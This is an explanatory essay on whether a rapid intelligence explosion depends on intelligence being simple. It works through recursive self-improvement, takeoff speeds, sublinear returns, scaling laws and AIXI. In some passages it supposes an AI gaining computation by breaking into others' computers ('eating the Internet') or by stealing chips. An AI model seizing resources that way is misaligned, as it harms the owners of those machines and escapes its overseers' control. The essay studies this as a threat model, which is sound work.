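# Does a rapid intelligence explosion require intelligence to be simple in structure?

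## What an intelligence explosion is, and what there is in an AI to improve

An intelligence explosion is a rise in the capability of artificial intelligence (AI) that feeds on itself and goes from about human level to far beyond it in a short time. The fastest version has an informal name, "foom". The argument that such a thing could happen comes from I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasoned in three steps:

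1. Suppose that people build an "ultraintelligent" machine, one that far surpasses every human being at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine can design better machines than people can.
3. Those better machines can do the same in their turn, and human intelligence falls far behind.

Good thought that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Many people have since questioned this, mostly at the third step, where Good left the repetition implicit. Chalmers (2010), a philosopher, filled in the reasoning in *The Singularity*. People designed the first machine, so designing it is within human ability. The machine is a better designer than they are, so it can design a machine better than any they could, and therefore better than itself. The next machine can do the same, and so on. Chalmers expected the series to reach systems as far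 above the cleverest human as that human is above a mouse, unless something such as a war or a decision to stop prevented it. The argument assumes that intelligence is a single thing that one system can have more of than another, an assumption Chalmers acknowledged and adopted for simplicity.

### Recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the work that produces better AI. The name suggests a program rewriting its own code, which is how Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, first presented it. *Hard Takeoff* (Yudkowsky, 2008) compares it to reinvesting the income from a bond. If an investor spends the income, total gains grow linearly, y = m·t. If the investor buys more bonds with it, the growth rate is proportional to the current total, dy/dt = m·y, and the total grows exponentially. An AI that improves its own ability to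 make improvements resembles the investor who reinvests, but Yudkowsky expected its growth either to level off quickly or to be much faster than exponential.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the term more widely. It covers an AI that edits its own files and one that builds an entirely new system, as well as cases where people still do nearly all the work and cases where the gains soon fizzle out. For the question of an explosion, modifying oneself and building a successor are equivalent, because either way a better AI does the next round of work. A reader commenting on *Hard Takeoff* argued in 2008 that if an AI can write a better AI, it makes no difference whether it calls the result "self". The same reader allowed that an AI might find it harder to give the same goals to a successor written from scratch, but that difficulty affects the successor's goals and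 doesn't stop the cycle of improvement.

In this wide sense, AI is already helping to improve AI. In November 2026 METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, published the findings of four researchers who had spent 11 weeks inside the AI company Anthropic. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), the researchers concluded that progress there, measured by scores on well-specified tests, was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. That speedup is still far short of an explosion, and outsiders cannot check the figure because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. One of Anthropic's founders agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but found it hard to say by how much.

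### What "fast" means

In the original picture of foom, an AI went from roughly human to vastly superhuman ability in weeks, days or even hours. Other writers have had much longer periods in mind. *Superintelligence 6*, a summary of one chapter of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, describes his three categories: a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. To be cautious, Chalmers allowed decades for each stage, but he thought years would not be unreasonable for the last one and noted that some people would say days.

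Estimates of how long an intelligence explosion would take vary partly because they start measuring at different points. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives a range from a few hours to a few years, depending on the starting point. The unit of measurement also matters. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky (2008) counted steps of computation instead of days. A processor running at two billion cycles a second performs about 10^15 steps in a week, 10^17 in two years and 10^19 in a century. On that scale, the range from a week to a century is narrow, and it would be something of a coincidence if an AI's rise fell within it. Yudkowsky expected the rise to be quick by human standards, but added that the core argument did not depend on it taking a week and would still hold if it took two years.

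Many forecasts now fall nearer to two years than to a week. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025, has AI pass the human level in the middle of 2027 and reach superintelligence by early 2028, well under a year later, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The group's model of December 2025 put a little over three years between AI that writes software almost unaided (May 2031) and AI far beyond human intelligence (July 2034). Isshiki (2026), in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, a Japanese report on the model, attributes the later dates to the model's allowance for power shortages, slow construction of data centres and limited supplies of chips. The dates have since moved earlier. In November 2026 the group's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, said that the explosion seemed set for 2027 after all, while Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly,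 There's No Time*, gave AI that can fully automate AI research less than an even chance of arriving that year. These are mostly claims about when an explosion begins, which is a separate question from how long it lasts.

The speed of such a process depends on how much each round of improvement adds and how long a round takes. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) illustrates this with the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons were delayed, coming from fission products that took time to break down. Without them, the reaction would have died away. If the prompt neutrons, which are released immediately, had reached 1.0006 on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second, more than a thousand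 times faster with the same return per round. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. For AI, it runs from when an AI starts work on a better AI to when the better AI starts work.

This is why the answer to the title question may depend on how fast an explosion a person has in mind. If a round of improvement takes three months, eight rounds fit into two years and none fits into a week. A foom measured in days would have to rely on changes that take effect almost at once, such as edits to a running system or a sudden supply of extra computers. That is easiest to imagine if one mechanism underlies everything the AI can do, so that a single good edit improves all of it. Over a few years there is time to train new models, run experiments and work on many separate parts in parallel. So a person could consistently hold that a one-week foom requires intelligence to be simple and that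 a two-year one does not.

### The recipe and the model

In 2008 nobody knew what exactly an AI would be improving when it improved AI. Systems like ChatGPT now provide a concrete case. Engineers write a learning recipe for such a system instead of writing its intelligence line by line. The recipe includes an architecture (the layout of a network of simple calculating units), a training procedure, and choices about data. The strengths of the network's connections are numbers called weights, which start out random. In the first and largest stage, pretraining, the procedure feeds the network a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next word or word fragment with the real one, and nudges the weights in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It does this over trillions of words, on thousands of chips. Later stages use smaller sets of chosen examples, as well as practice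 problems whose answers a computer can check, for instance in mathematics or programming. On these problems, the procedure strengthens whatever led to a correct answer. The network that results from all these stages is the trained model.

The recipe is far smaller than the model. A bare working version of the recipe fits into a few hundred lines of code, although the code for running it at a leading company's scale is much longer. OpenAI's GPT-3, a model from 2020, has 175 billion weights, and nobody chose any of them by hand. Good expected something similar and wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would probably contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". Another reader who commented on *Hard Takeoff* predicted that an AI's working code would be fairly small and already well optimised, while its "mind" would be a huge mass of learned coefficients. The commenter concluded that an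 AI would gain little by optimising its code further and might be no better at reorganising its network than people are at reorganising their brains, which they do not understand either. The commenter still thought that such an AI could build a better successor.

The claim that an AI's intelligence is simple could mean two things. One is that the recipe for building it is short, which is roughly true of present-day AI. The other is that the trained model works internally by one general method. A short recipe does not settle the second question, because applying it to a vast and varied body of text might produce one general problem-solver or thousands of separate skills. Which meaning matters more depends partly on what one takes intelligence to be. Ord cites the AI researcher François Chollet's view that intelligence is efficiency at learning new abilities, rather than the abilities themselves.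 *What I Think, If Not Why* similarly holds that intelligence is about being able to learn many things and lies mostly in the architecture. On such a view the recipe is the natural place to look for simplicity, while someone who cares about what a system can do will look at the trained model.

The distinction also matters in practice, because a better recipe has no effect until it is used in a new training run. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) note that training a system from scratch takes months, though they see possible ways around the delay.

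### What there is to improve

An AI trying to build better AI could work on the chips, the amount of computation, the data, the way the model is designed and trained, or the tools around it. These are very different jobs, and some take much longer than others.

Chips are the slowest to improve. AI could design better chips for existing factories to make, or it could develop new ways of making chips. Ord estimates that one round of improvement would take decades in the extreme case, which is developing a successor to the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print today's finest circuits. But faster chips also speed up the AI that designs the next ones. Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, worked through an idealised version of this in 1985. If the first doubling of computing speed takes two years and the designers are themselves programs running on the new chips, the second doubling takes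 one year, the third takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Real chips will not follow this pattern, because each doubling has taken more labour and capital than the one before, new factories take time to build, and physics limits how far chips can improve.

An AI can get more computation by using more chips, without needing better ones. It could earn the money to rent computers, or it could break into other people's. *Hard Takeoff* emphasizes this possibility, which it calls "eating the Internet". Yudkowsky guessed that an AI partway between brute-force search and human understanding might need 10,000 times the computing power to improve itself ten times as fast. That speedup is small relative to the added computing power, but if computers are easy to acquire, the AI can add them very quickly, and every later improvement to its software then runs on all of them.

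Data limits what a model can learn, even if everything else about the model improves. Ord points out that the available text lacks a lot of information, especially what people don't put into words. Much recent progress has come from practice problems with checkable answers, and he thinks performance may level off where answers can't be checked. AI can help by writing new problems and building new practice environments, but for some subjects somebody has to run real-world experiments.

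Improvements to the training recipe can reduce the computation needed for training, so that the same model arrives sooner, or make the resulting model more capable. Some can also be applied to a finished model through fine-tuning, a short period of further training that adjusts the existing weights. According to Ord, each round of improving pretraining takes months. The classic explosion scenario relies on software improvements like these and doesn't require new chip factories. Eth and Davidson argue that the self-improvement loop could sustain itself on a fixed stock of chips, though they grant that testing new ideas often takes a lot of computation.

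The tools around the model are the quickest to change. This ordinary software, called a harness or scaffold, lets the model search the web, run code, keep notes, or hand parts of a job to copies of itself. An AI can rewrite its own harness in seconds. Ord doubts that this leads far by itself, since a fixed model will probably soon run out of useful changes to make to its harness. More generally, he argues that each of the very short loops covers only a small part of what makes an AI good at AI research.

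An explosion could involve several of these at once. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, distinguish one driven by software alone, one that adds better chip technology, and a "full-stack" one that also includes chip production. They expect the broader kinds to start more gradually, but think these could still become very fast and remain possible even if the software loop stalls.

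### Two questions in one

Whether this leads to an explosion depends first on how hard intelligence is to improve. Good's series of ever better machines could keep improving forever and still level off. If the first machine designs a successor 10% better than itself, that successor designs one 5% better, the next 2.5%, and so on, no machine will ever be more than about 21% better than the first. Yudkowsky treats the return on reinvested intelligence as the central unknown, with possible outcomes ranging from a "fizzle" to an explosion. In 2022 DragonGod, a writer on the forum LessWrong, called the pessimistic view of these returns the hard intelligence hypothesis.

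The other question is whether intelligence is a single method that an AI could improve once and for all, or a collection of specialised parts that each need work of their own. This was one of the main disagreements between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson in their 2008 exchange, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). It is separate from the question of how easy intelligence is to improve, although people tend to assume that simple means easy and complicated means hard. A single method might be hard to improve because it is already close to as good as it can get. A collection of a thousand parts might improve very fast if each part were easy to improve and the AI could work on all of them at once.

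## The hypothesis that intelligence gets harder to increase

DragonGod's hard intelligence hypothesis, from May 2022, concerns how much work it takes to make each machine in Good's series better than the last. It holds that returns on intelligence are sublinear in the resources used to increase it, so doubling the resources less than doubles the gain. These resources include money, time, data, computation and intelligence itself, since each design depends partly on how intelligent its designer is.

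DragonGod worked out the consequences of this hypothesis for a series of AIs in which each designs the next. A0 is the first AI intelligent enough to design a successor, A1 is that successor, and the series continues until it nears whatever limits intelligence has. DragonGod assumes a linear scale of intelligence, on which equal differences in score are equal differences in capability, and gives A0 a score of 100.

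Such a chain could climb quickly or slowly. According to DragonGod, people who expect foom rely on two further assumptions, often without stating them:

- Later steps take less effort than earlier ones, so that building A6 is easier for A5 than building A3 was for A2.
- A more intelligent agent can add a given number of points with less effort than a less intelligent one.

"Effort" here means the resources needed relative to those an agent can get, since a more capable agent can probably get more. If the assumptions are true, the time between generations shrinks or the gain per generation grows, and DragonGod thought either would be enough for a fast takeoff.

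DragonGod expected self-improvement to slow down if intelligence is hard, meaning that the gain from parent to successor, with effort held constant, is a sublinear function of the parent's level. DragonGod inferred that later generations would take longer, perhaps six months instead of one, and that gains would shrink, perhaps from 50 points to 20. AI would still become vastly superhuman eventually, but progress beyond human level would take longer than the final stretch leading up to it. DragonGod deliberately offered no evidence for the hypothesis, calling it a strong intuition and asking only what would follow if it were true.

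### Sublinear returns in numbers

Part of that inference fails. Suppose that an agent at level 100 builds a successor 10 points better, and that the gain is proportional to the parent's level raised to a power q. An agent at level 400 then gains about 53 points if q = 1.2, 20 if q = 0.5, and 5 if q = −0.5. Returns are sublinear for both of the lower values of q, but the gains shrink only when q is negative. The claim that gains shrink is therefore much stronger than the claim that returns are sublinear.

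For any q below 1, the percentage gain shrinks as the level rises. At q = 0.5, the successor is 10% better at level 100 but only 5% better at level 400. The first doubling therefore takes about 8 generations, the second 12 and the third 17. Progress slows when measured in doublings, even though each generation gains more points than the last.

The same example undermines DragonGod's condition for a fast takeoff. At q = 0.5, each generation gains more points than the one before, yet growth is only quadratic. For an explosion, the gains have to grow faster than the level of intelligence itself.

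A continuous equation makes this easier to see. If rounds of improvement are short and all take the same time, the chain behaves roughly like

dA/dt = k·A^p

where A is capability, k is a constant that sets the pace, and p is the growth exponent, here equal to q. Growth is explosive only if p is above 1. The table continues the example, with a gain of 10 points at level 100.

| p | Gain at level 400 | Rounds to pass level 1,000 | Growth over time |
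|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 53 | 20 | Faster than exponential |
| 1 | 40 | 25 | Exponential |
| 0.5 | 20 | 44 | Quadratic |
| 0 | 10 | 90 | Linear |
| −0.5 | 5 | 204 | Slower than linear |

Over a tenfold rise, the difference between explosive growth (p = 1.2) and quadratic growth (p = 0.5) is fairly small, at 20 rounds against 44. But a thousandfold rise takes 42 rounds with explosive growth and more than 600 with quadratic growth. So the hypothesis is a strong objection to the claim that an AI will end up thousands of times more capable, but a much weaker one to the claim that an AI will quickly become ten times more capable. If a round took a week, even quadratic growth would produce a tenfold rise within a year. At three months per round, it would take 11 years. If more capable agents also finish their rounds sooner, p is higher than q, so sublinear gains per round can still produce explosive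 growth.

When p is above 1, the solution of the equation reaches infinity in a finite time. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2024) criticises a model of Bostrom's in which intelligence has doubled after 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects intelligence to become literally infinite. The equation describes only part of the process, and some limit will take effect before that point.

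Ord also shows that considering only powers of A leaves out some possibilities. If dA/dt = A·log(A), growth is doubly exponential, which is far faster than exponential, but capability is still finite at every date. For a general rule dA/dt = f(A), the time needed for capability to rise by a small amount dA is dA/f(A). Adding up these times over all higher levels gives the time needed to reach infinity. The curve has a vertical asymptote if and only if this sum is finite.

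This sum covers every level up to infinity, including levels that no AI has reached. Ord concludes that measurements over a limited range can neither establish nor rule out growth of this kind, because faster progress at some levels can offset slow progress at others. He would still count a measured exponent above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, and one below 1 as some evidence against. But an explosion that stops far above human level only needs p to stay above 1 for long enough, not an asymptote. DragonGod challenged believers in foom to show a sizeable range in which p is above 1.

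### The choice of scale

All these exponents depend on A having a meaningful scale, and Ord uses chess to illustrate the difficulty. Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength, are logarithms of a more basic measure in which the ratio of two players' strengths equals the odds that one beats the other. Every 400 Elo points multiply the odds by ten. A program that gains 50 points a year improves linearly in Elo (p = 0), but its odds against a fixed opponent rise by a third each year, which is exponential growth (p = 1).

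"Hard" therefore has no fixed meaning until we choose a scale. If it means that p is below 1, switching from odds to Elo is enough to make intelligence hard. Whether growth has a vertical asymptote depends less on the scale, because if a quantity goes to infinity at some date, its logarithm does too. So people who disagree about whether to use a measure or its logarithm can still agree on whether growth is heading for an asymptote, though they may disagree about whether it is faster than exponential.

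Scores with a maximum are more misleading. An AI that gets each step of a task right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without a mistake. At 99.9%, it has an even chance of completing about 693, so a gain of less than one percentage point in accuracy lets it do tasks ten times as long. At 100%, the length becomes infinite. Ord thinks that METR's "time horizon", a widely used measure based on how long a person would take to do the tasks an AI can complete, behaves somewhat like this. It has risen exponentially or faster in recent years. But he argues that even an infinite time horizon would show only that the AI was perfectly reliable at the kinds of tasks tested. It might still be poor at learning from few examples, or at creative work.

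DragonGod later tried to make the model of succession more exact. In the new version, an agent's successor is the most capable agent it can build within a fixed period using all its resources, and a series of successors forms a lineage. DragonGod wanted to find an upper limit on how fast capability could rise along a lineage, which would guarantee a minimum length for the takeoff. The model covered only better designs and excluded gains from additional computers or data. But the definitions assumed a numerical measure of capability, and DragonGod stopped before deriving a growth curve or a limit. One reader objected that the work so far was all preparation. DragonGod eventually called the whole framework terrible and its rigour premature.

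Many recent models avoid the problem by measuring something with clearer units, usually how much computation an AI needs to do a given amount of work. They therefore no longer describe intelligence itself. Ord calls what they describe an "efficiency explosion", in which the number of AI workers grows rapidly while each remains about as clever as before. He regards this as something like a lower bound, because an AI could also spend part of its effort on becoming cleverer.

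### Returns to computation

The most precise measurements of returns in AI are the scaling laws, which became prominent in 2020. They relate a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, to the size of the model, the amount of training data and the computation used in training. The loss falls as a power of each input, with a small exponent. If the exponent for computation is 0.05, for example, ten times as much computation reduces the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much. Thorstad points out that these returns are well below proportional, and that a shortage of any one input can limit the gains from the others.

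These results support the hard intelligence hypothesis for one resource, computation, when the training method is fixed. They are weaker evidence about AI that improves AI. Loss is only indirectly related to what a model can do, and a small reduction in errors can greatly lengthen the tasks it can complete. AI researchers also work to change the training method, and a better method can lower the loss at every level of computation. Finally, the 2020 laws describe only pretraining and leave out later training on problems with checkable answers.

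Thorstad finds a similar pattern outside language models. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs. In each field, exponential growth in computing power produced no more than linear gains in performance. However, the survey measures performance in chess and Go by Elo rating, which rises linearly when the odds of beating a given opponent rise exponentially, so those gains could equally be called exponential. Thorstad invites believers in an explosion to propose better measures. This is a fair challenge, since they would have to show that some measure that matters for AI research grows at least in proportion to its inputs.

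Better software can also achieve what would otherwise require much more computing power. Yudkowsky compares Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, with the later program Deep Rybka 3. Deep Blue was rated about 2,700 and ran on hardware that performed 11.8 billion operations a second. Deep Rybka 3 was rated 3,202 on an ordinary processor that performed 2.4 billion. The rating gap corresponds to odds of about 18 to 1 in favor of Deep Rybka 3, which used about a fifth of the computing power.

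There are also mathematical reasons why longer thinking tends to yield less and less. If an AI generates many designs whose quality follows a normal distribution, the best of 10 will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 1,000 about 3.2 and the best of a million about 4.9. If very good designs are rare enough (technically, if the distribution has a moment-generating function), the expected quality of the best one grows no faster than the logarithm of the number tried. Planning ahead is limited in a similar way. If every step offers ten options, looking one step further takes ten times as much computation, so the depth of the search grows only logarithmically with computation. Good rules of thumb for discarding options can reduce the ten to three, but the computation needed still grows exponentially with depth.

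Returns can be better than logarithmic if a few designs are far better than the rest and the AI can recognise them reliably. For example, if the chance that a design's quality exceeds x falls as 1/x², then trying 100 times as many designs produces a best one about ten times as good. Returns can also be better than logarithmic if each extra step of planning adds more benefit than the one before. An AI can also run an experiment, which may teach it more than any further analysis of what it already knows.

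Poor returns to brute force can even make a cleverer designer more valuable. If design quality is normally distributed, an AI whose average design is one standard deviation better than another AI's needs about 50 attempts to match the other's best of 1,000. With an advantage of two standard deviations, it needs about six. Computation can therefore have steeply diminishing returns while improvements in the AI itself greatly reduce the amount needed. The example doesn't show how hard those improvements are to find.

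### Arguments from computational complexity

Some sceptics base the hypothesis on computational complexity theory, which studies how the work required to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. The writer Ramez Naam argued that designing a mind probably gets harder as the intelligence wanted increases. If the difficulty grows as the square of that intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design one only about 1.4 times as intelligent as the team, or 70% as intelligent as itself. Each successor would then be less intelligent than the AI that designed it.

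In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the independent researcher Gwern replies that the calculation makes no sense as it stands, because the AI could copy itself and get a successor 100% as intelligent with almost no effort. Naam's argument works better if a fixed amount of computation produces a smaller improvement at each level, in which case intelligence may approach a ceiling. But Gwern notes that the same relationship also means each doubling of intelligence takes more computation than the last, so there is a ceiling only if the AI cannot get more computers. Gwern thinks an intelligent AI could get thousands or millions of times as many.

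The essay also questions how much the theorems imply about practical problems, since many of them concern exact solutions in the worst case. The best-known example is the travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest route through a set of cities. No known method can solve every large case exactly in a reasonable time. Yet people have solved a case with 85,900 cities, and for a tour of 1.9 million places they have found a route within 0.05% of the shortest possible, which is close enough for most users. Complexity theory also leaves out differences in speed between two systems that face the same problem, and it applies to human brains as much as to computers.

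Gwern adds that a small advantage can have large consequences, especially in competition. A slight edge in each decision can make victory nearly certain over a long series of them. Based on their ratings at the time, the chess program Komodo would have scored about 94% against Magnus Carlsen at his peak and won about 99.8% of five-game matches.

These replies defeat the claim that complexity theory sets a low ceiling on AI, but they are less effective against the claim that progress will be gradual. If each doubling of intelligence takes far more computers than the last, the pace depends on how fast the AI can buy, build or steal them, so the replies are consistent with much of what DragonGod proposed. A slight advantage also matters more in chess than in research, because a slightly worse chess player loses the game, while a research problem gets no easier when one's rivals are slower.

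### Harder ideas and better researchers

Thorstad argues more broadly, from the history of research, that progress gets harder as the easier discoveries are made. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the fish left after the easy catches are deeper and warier. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research produced more than 40 drugs approved in the United States. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but only because companies used vastly more labour and capital as the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold. He argues that AI researchers will meet the same difficulty because it comes from the problem, regardless of who works on it.

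The economist Charles Jones built this effect into a model of growth in 1995, and several recent studies have applied the model to AI. As Ord explains it, the level of technology A improves according to

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

Here L is the number of researchers and δ is their basic productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work, so doubling their number less than doubles their output. The exponent β is positive because researchers find the easiest ideas first. With a constant number of researchers, growth is slower than exponential, much as we would expect under the hard intelligence hypothesis.

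The result changes if the researchers are AIs. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and C a fixed stock of computing power. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L = C·A. Substituting this into the equation gives a growth exponent of p = 1 + λ − β. If λ = 0.7, growth is explosive when β = 0.5 (p = 1.2) but not when β = 1 (p = 0.7). Ideas get harder to find in both cases. An explosion requires λ to be larger than β, so that the research workforce grows fast enough to make up for the harder problems.

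Chip performance doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, or about 21 times. Research productivity fell eighteen-fold, so keeping up that pace required eighteen times the research effort, or slightly more than four doublings. If each doubling in chip performance had also doubled research effort, effort would have grown much more than the industry needed. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about the chipmaker Intel, whose investment grew exponentially but more slowly than the computing power it obtained. The record therefore supports the claim that research gets harder, but not the claim that a self-improving process would slow down. It also doesn't show that chips could have driven an explosion by themselves, given the construction delays and physical limits mentioned earlier.

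Historical records also contain almost no evidence about DragonGod's curve, which concerns what happens when the researcher becomes more intelligent and effort stays the same. Yudkowsky observes that people with essentially the same kind of brain produced all the technology in recorded history. The records therefore show what happens when more people of roughly constant ability work on harder problems.

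Chalmers tried to fill the gap with the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His example was Turing, who was only somewhat more capable than an average person but helped design the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the beginning of the field, when the easiest discoveries were still available. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent but still unable to do what Turing did, so the example may reflect a talent for design rather than intelligence. Both objections seem right. They leave the thesis unsupported but do not show that it is false.

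The two sides also disagree about which has the burden of proof. Thorstad considers sustained explosive growth an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence. A 1960 model extrapolated the accelerating growth of the world's population to predict an infinite population in 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the United Nations has projected that the population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100. The example is a good reason not to assume that a trend will continue just because it has so far. But Thorstad is mainly arguing against the claim that AI will become orders of magnitude more intelligent than humans, and he accepts that diminishing returns may not be much of an obstacle to a modest advance over the present.

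Yudkowsky accepts that the evidence is mixed and sets out three positions on it:

- **Fizzle.** Work w yields an improvement of only log(w), so reinvesting it adds almost nothing. With w = 1,000, the first return is about 6.91, and reinvesting it raises the total return by less than 0.01. A million copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would achieve little more than one.
- **Combustion.** AI joins an economy that already reinvests its gains and has grown roughly exponentially. Growth speeds up gradually as AI takes over more of the work, perhaps until the economy doubles every month to every year. He attributes roughly this view to Hanson.
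- **Explosion.** People have never been able to use their discoveries to enlarge or speed up their own brains. An AI can do the equivalent, so its growth should be much faster than anything in human history.

The calculation for a fizzle converges because it assumes that the AI does the original work only once. If the AI instead works continuously, and improves at a rate proportional to the logarithm of its capability, then dA/dt = k·log(A). Its capability then grows slightly faster than linearly and never levels off. These logarithmic returns rule out an explosion but allow steady progress for as long as the equation holds.

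Yudkowsky favours the third position but doesn't claim that history proves it. World output has grown exponentially. The number of scientific papers has doubled about every 27 years, yet he doubts that the world changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. He thinks it is a mistake to model AI on any one of these curves, because each describes a different kind of investment in a different kind of problem. He proposes explaining each curve first, for example by treating progress in chess as a function of computing power and the time engineers spend on the software.

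If returns differ so much between kinds of work, an AI's overall progress depends on how those kinds combine. An AI can play millions of chess games against itself, but somebody has to give a drug to patients to find out whether it works. Thorstad uses the running time of an algorithm to show how much one slow part can matter. If nine-tenths of the running time is cut to almost nothing and the remaining tenth doesn't change, the algorithm runs at most ten times faster. Whether this limit applies to intelligence depends on whether intelligence has separate parts like these and whether an AI can find a way around the slow ones.

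## One general algorithm or many specialised parts

DragonGod asked whether general intelligence has separate parts in another post from 2022, *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?*. The post borrows Yudkowsky's definition of general intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimisation", which means finding good solutions to problems in many different fields without using too many resources. DragonGod describes two ways a system could do this:

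- Compact intelligence uses one efficient algorithm for all or most of the problems that come up in the real world, and that algorithm isn't itself an assembly of many narrow ones.
- Ensemble intelligence joins many narrow problem-solvers, each good at one kind of problem or a few. It also needs procedures for choosing among them, creating new ones and combining their results. Intelligence has to work this way if no compact algorithm exists, or if every candidate is hopelessly slow.

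The question would be trivial without the word "efficient", because guessing at random eventually solves any problem that has a finite number of possible answers. A program that checks names at random needs about a million tries on average to find a name in an alphabetical list of a million. A program that keeps halving the list needs at most 20, but it works only because the list is in order. DragonGod asks only that a compact algorithm solve the kinds of problems that actually occur, not every imaginable problem.

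The two models are the ends of a range. DragonGod expected real intelligence to lie near one end or the other and leaned towards the ensemble, mainly because the human brain seems to contain specialised parts.

### Four meanings of "simple"

People who call intelligence simple may mean any of four things:

1. It has no separate parts. This is what DragonGod means by "compact".
2. It is short to describe. The usual measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a thing. A million alternating 0s and 1s have very low complexity, while a record of a million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits.
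3. Few insights are still missing. This depends on what researchers already know. If building a mind takes 100 separate ideas and people have found 98 of them, the mind is complicated but only two ideas away.
4. It is improvable at one point, so that a single change makes the system better at everything.

Something can be simple in one of these ways but not the others. A thousand unrelated programs on one computer have many parts and need a long description, but a faster processor speeds up all of them. A password of 20 random letters is short, but somebody who doesn't know it would have to search through about 2 × 10^28 possibilities. A short description of intelligence could be equally hard to find, and it could leave out most of what a finished system needs. According to Summify's summary of an interview with him, Chollet thinks the code for a true general intelligence might take fewer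 than 10,000 lines but would work on a separate base of knowledge.

### AIXI, a short definition that no computer can run

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised AIXI, a theoretical agent meant to be as intelligent as possible. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, points out that its definition fits on one line. He expects models of human intelligence to be messy but thinks ideal rational behaviour has a simple description. He compares this to the rule z → z² + c, which produces endlessly intricate fractal images when a computer applies it repeatedly.

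AIXI deals with an unknown world one step at a time. At each step it takes an action, then receives an observation and a numerical reward. It tries to collect as much reward as possible, and it chooses each action as follows:

1. It considers every world that a computer program could simulate.
2. It gives more weight to simpler worlds. Roughly, each extra bit in a world's program halves the weight, so a program 10 bits longer counts about a thousandth as much.
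3. It shifts weight towards the worlds that best predicted what it has observed so far.
4. It works out the consequences of every possible plan in every world, and takes the action with the highest expected reward on the weighted average.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, write this average as ξ = Σ w_ν·ν, where ν stands for a possible world and w_ν for its weight. Solomonoff induction, the prediction method behind it, does almost as well as a forecaster who knows the true rules from the start. If that forecaster would make E errors, Solomonoff induction makes at most E plus a term that grows like the square root of E.

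DragonGod counts AIXI as not compact, even though its description may be short. DragonGod doesn't explain why, but AIXI fails the definition because a compact algorithm has to be efficient, and AIXI is not. Another possible reason is that AIXI's predictions blend infinitely many separate models, each suited to a different world. But the same formula chooses every action, whatever the problem, so one could also see AIXI as a single process. Whether a system has parts can evidently depend on how one describes it.

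No computer can run AIXI, which Hutter acknowledged as the model's major drawback in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. For some quantities that a computer can't calculate outright, a program can keep revising its answer and eventually settle on the right one, although nobody can tell when it has done so. Leike and Hutter proved that even this is impossible for AIXI in its standard form. One obstacle is that two actions may have exactly equal value, and it is very hard to establish whether they do. The other is that the standard definition of long-run value counts only futures in which the agent survives forever. Leike and Hutter avoid both problems by letting the agent settle for an action within a small margin of the best and by defining value one step at a time. A program can eventually settle on the choices of this modified agent.

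Simplified versions of AIXI do run on real computers. Hutter reports that one learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a small version of poker by trial and error, without being told the rules. These achievements are modest compared with what AIXI could do in theory. So ideal intelligence may well have a short description, but AIXI is only weak evidence that practical intelligence does, because carrying out its short definition would take an impossible amount of computation.

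### Single processes, makers of specialists and fixed sets

A reader commenting on DragonGod's post objected that there are three conceivable kinds of intelligent system, where DragonGod had described two:

- a single process that handles every task without any internal adaptation;
- a maker of specialists, which needs special processes for particular kinds of task but can create them when it meets a new kind;
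- a fixed set of specialists, which can do little beyond what its existing members can do.

DragonGod replied that the ensemble model mostly referred to a system that creates specialists. A fixed set of specialists seemed impractical because there are too many kinds of problem to prepare for in advance, and DragonGod had not considered it a candidate for general intelligence.

This makes an ensemble much easier to improve than the name suggests. The reader argued that improving either the maker of the specialists or whatever they all run on would help in every field. DragonGod agreed that the maker could improve, but expected this mostly to help the system learn new fields faster, without making it more accurate in the ones it had already learned.

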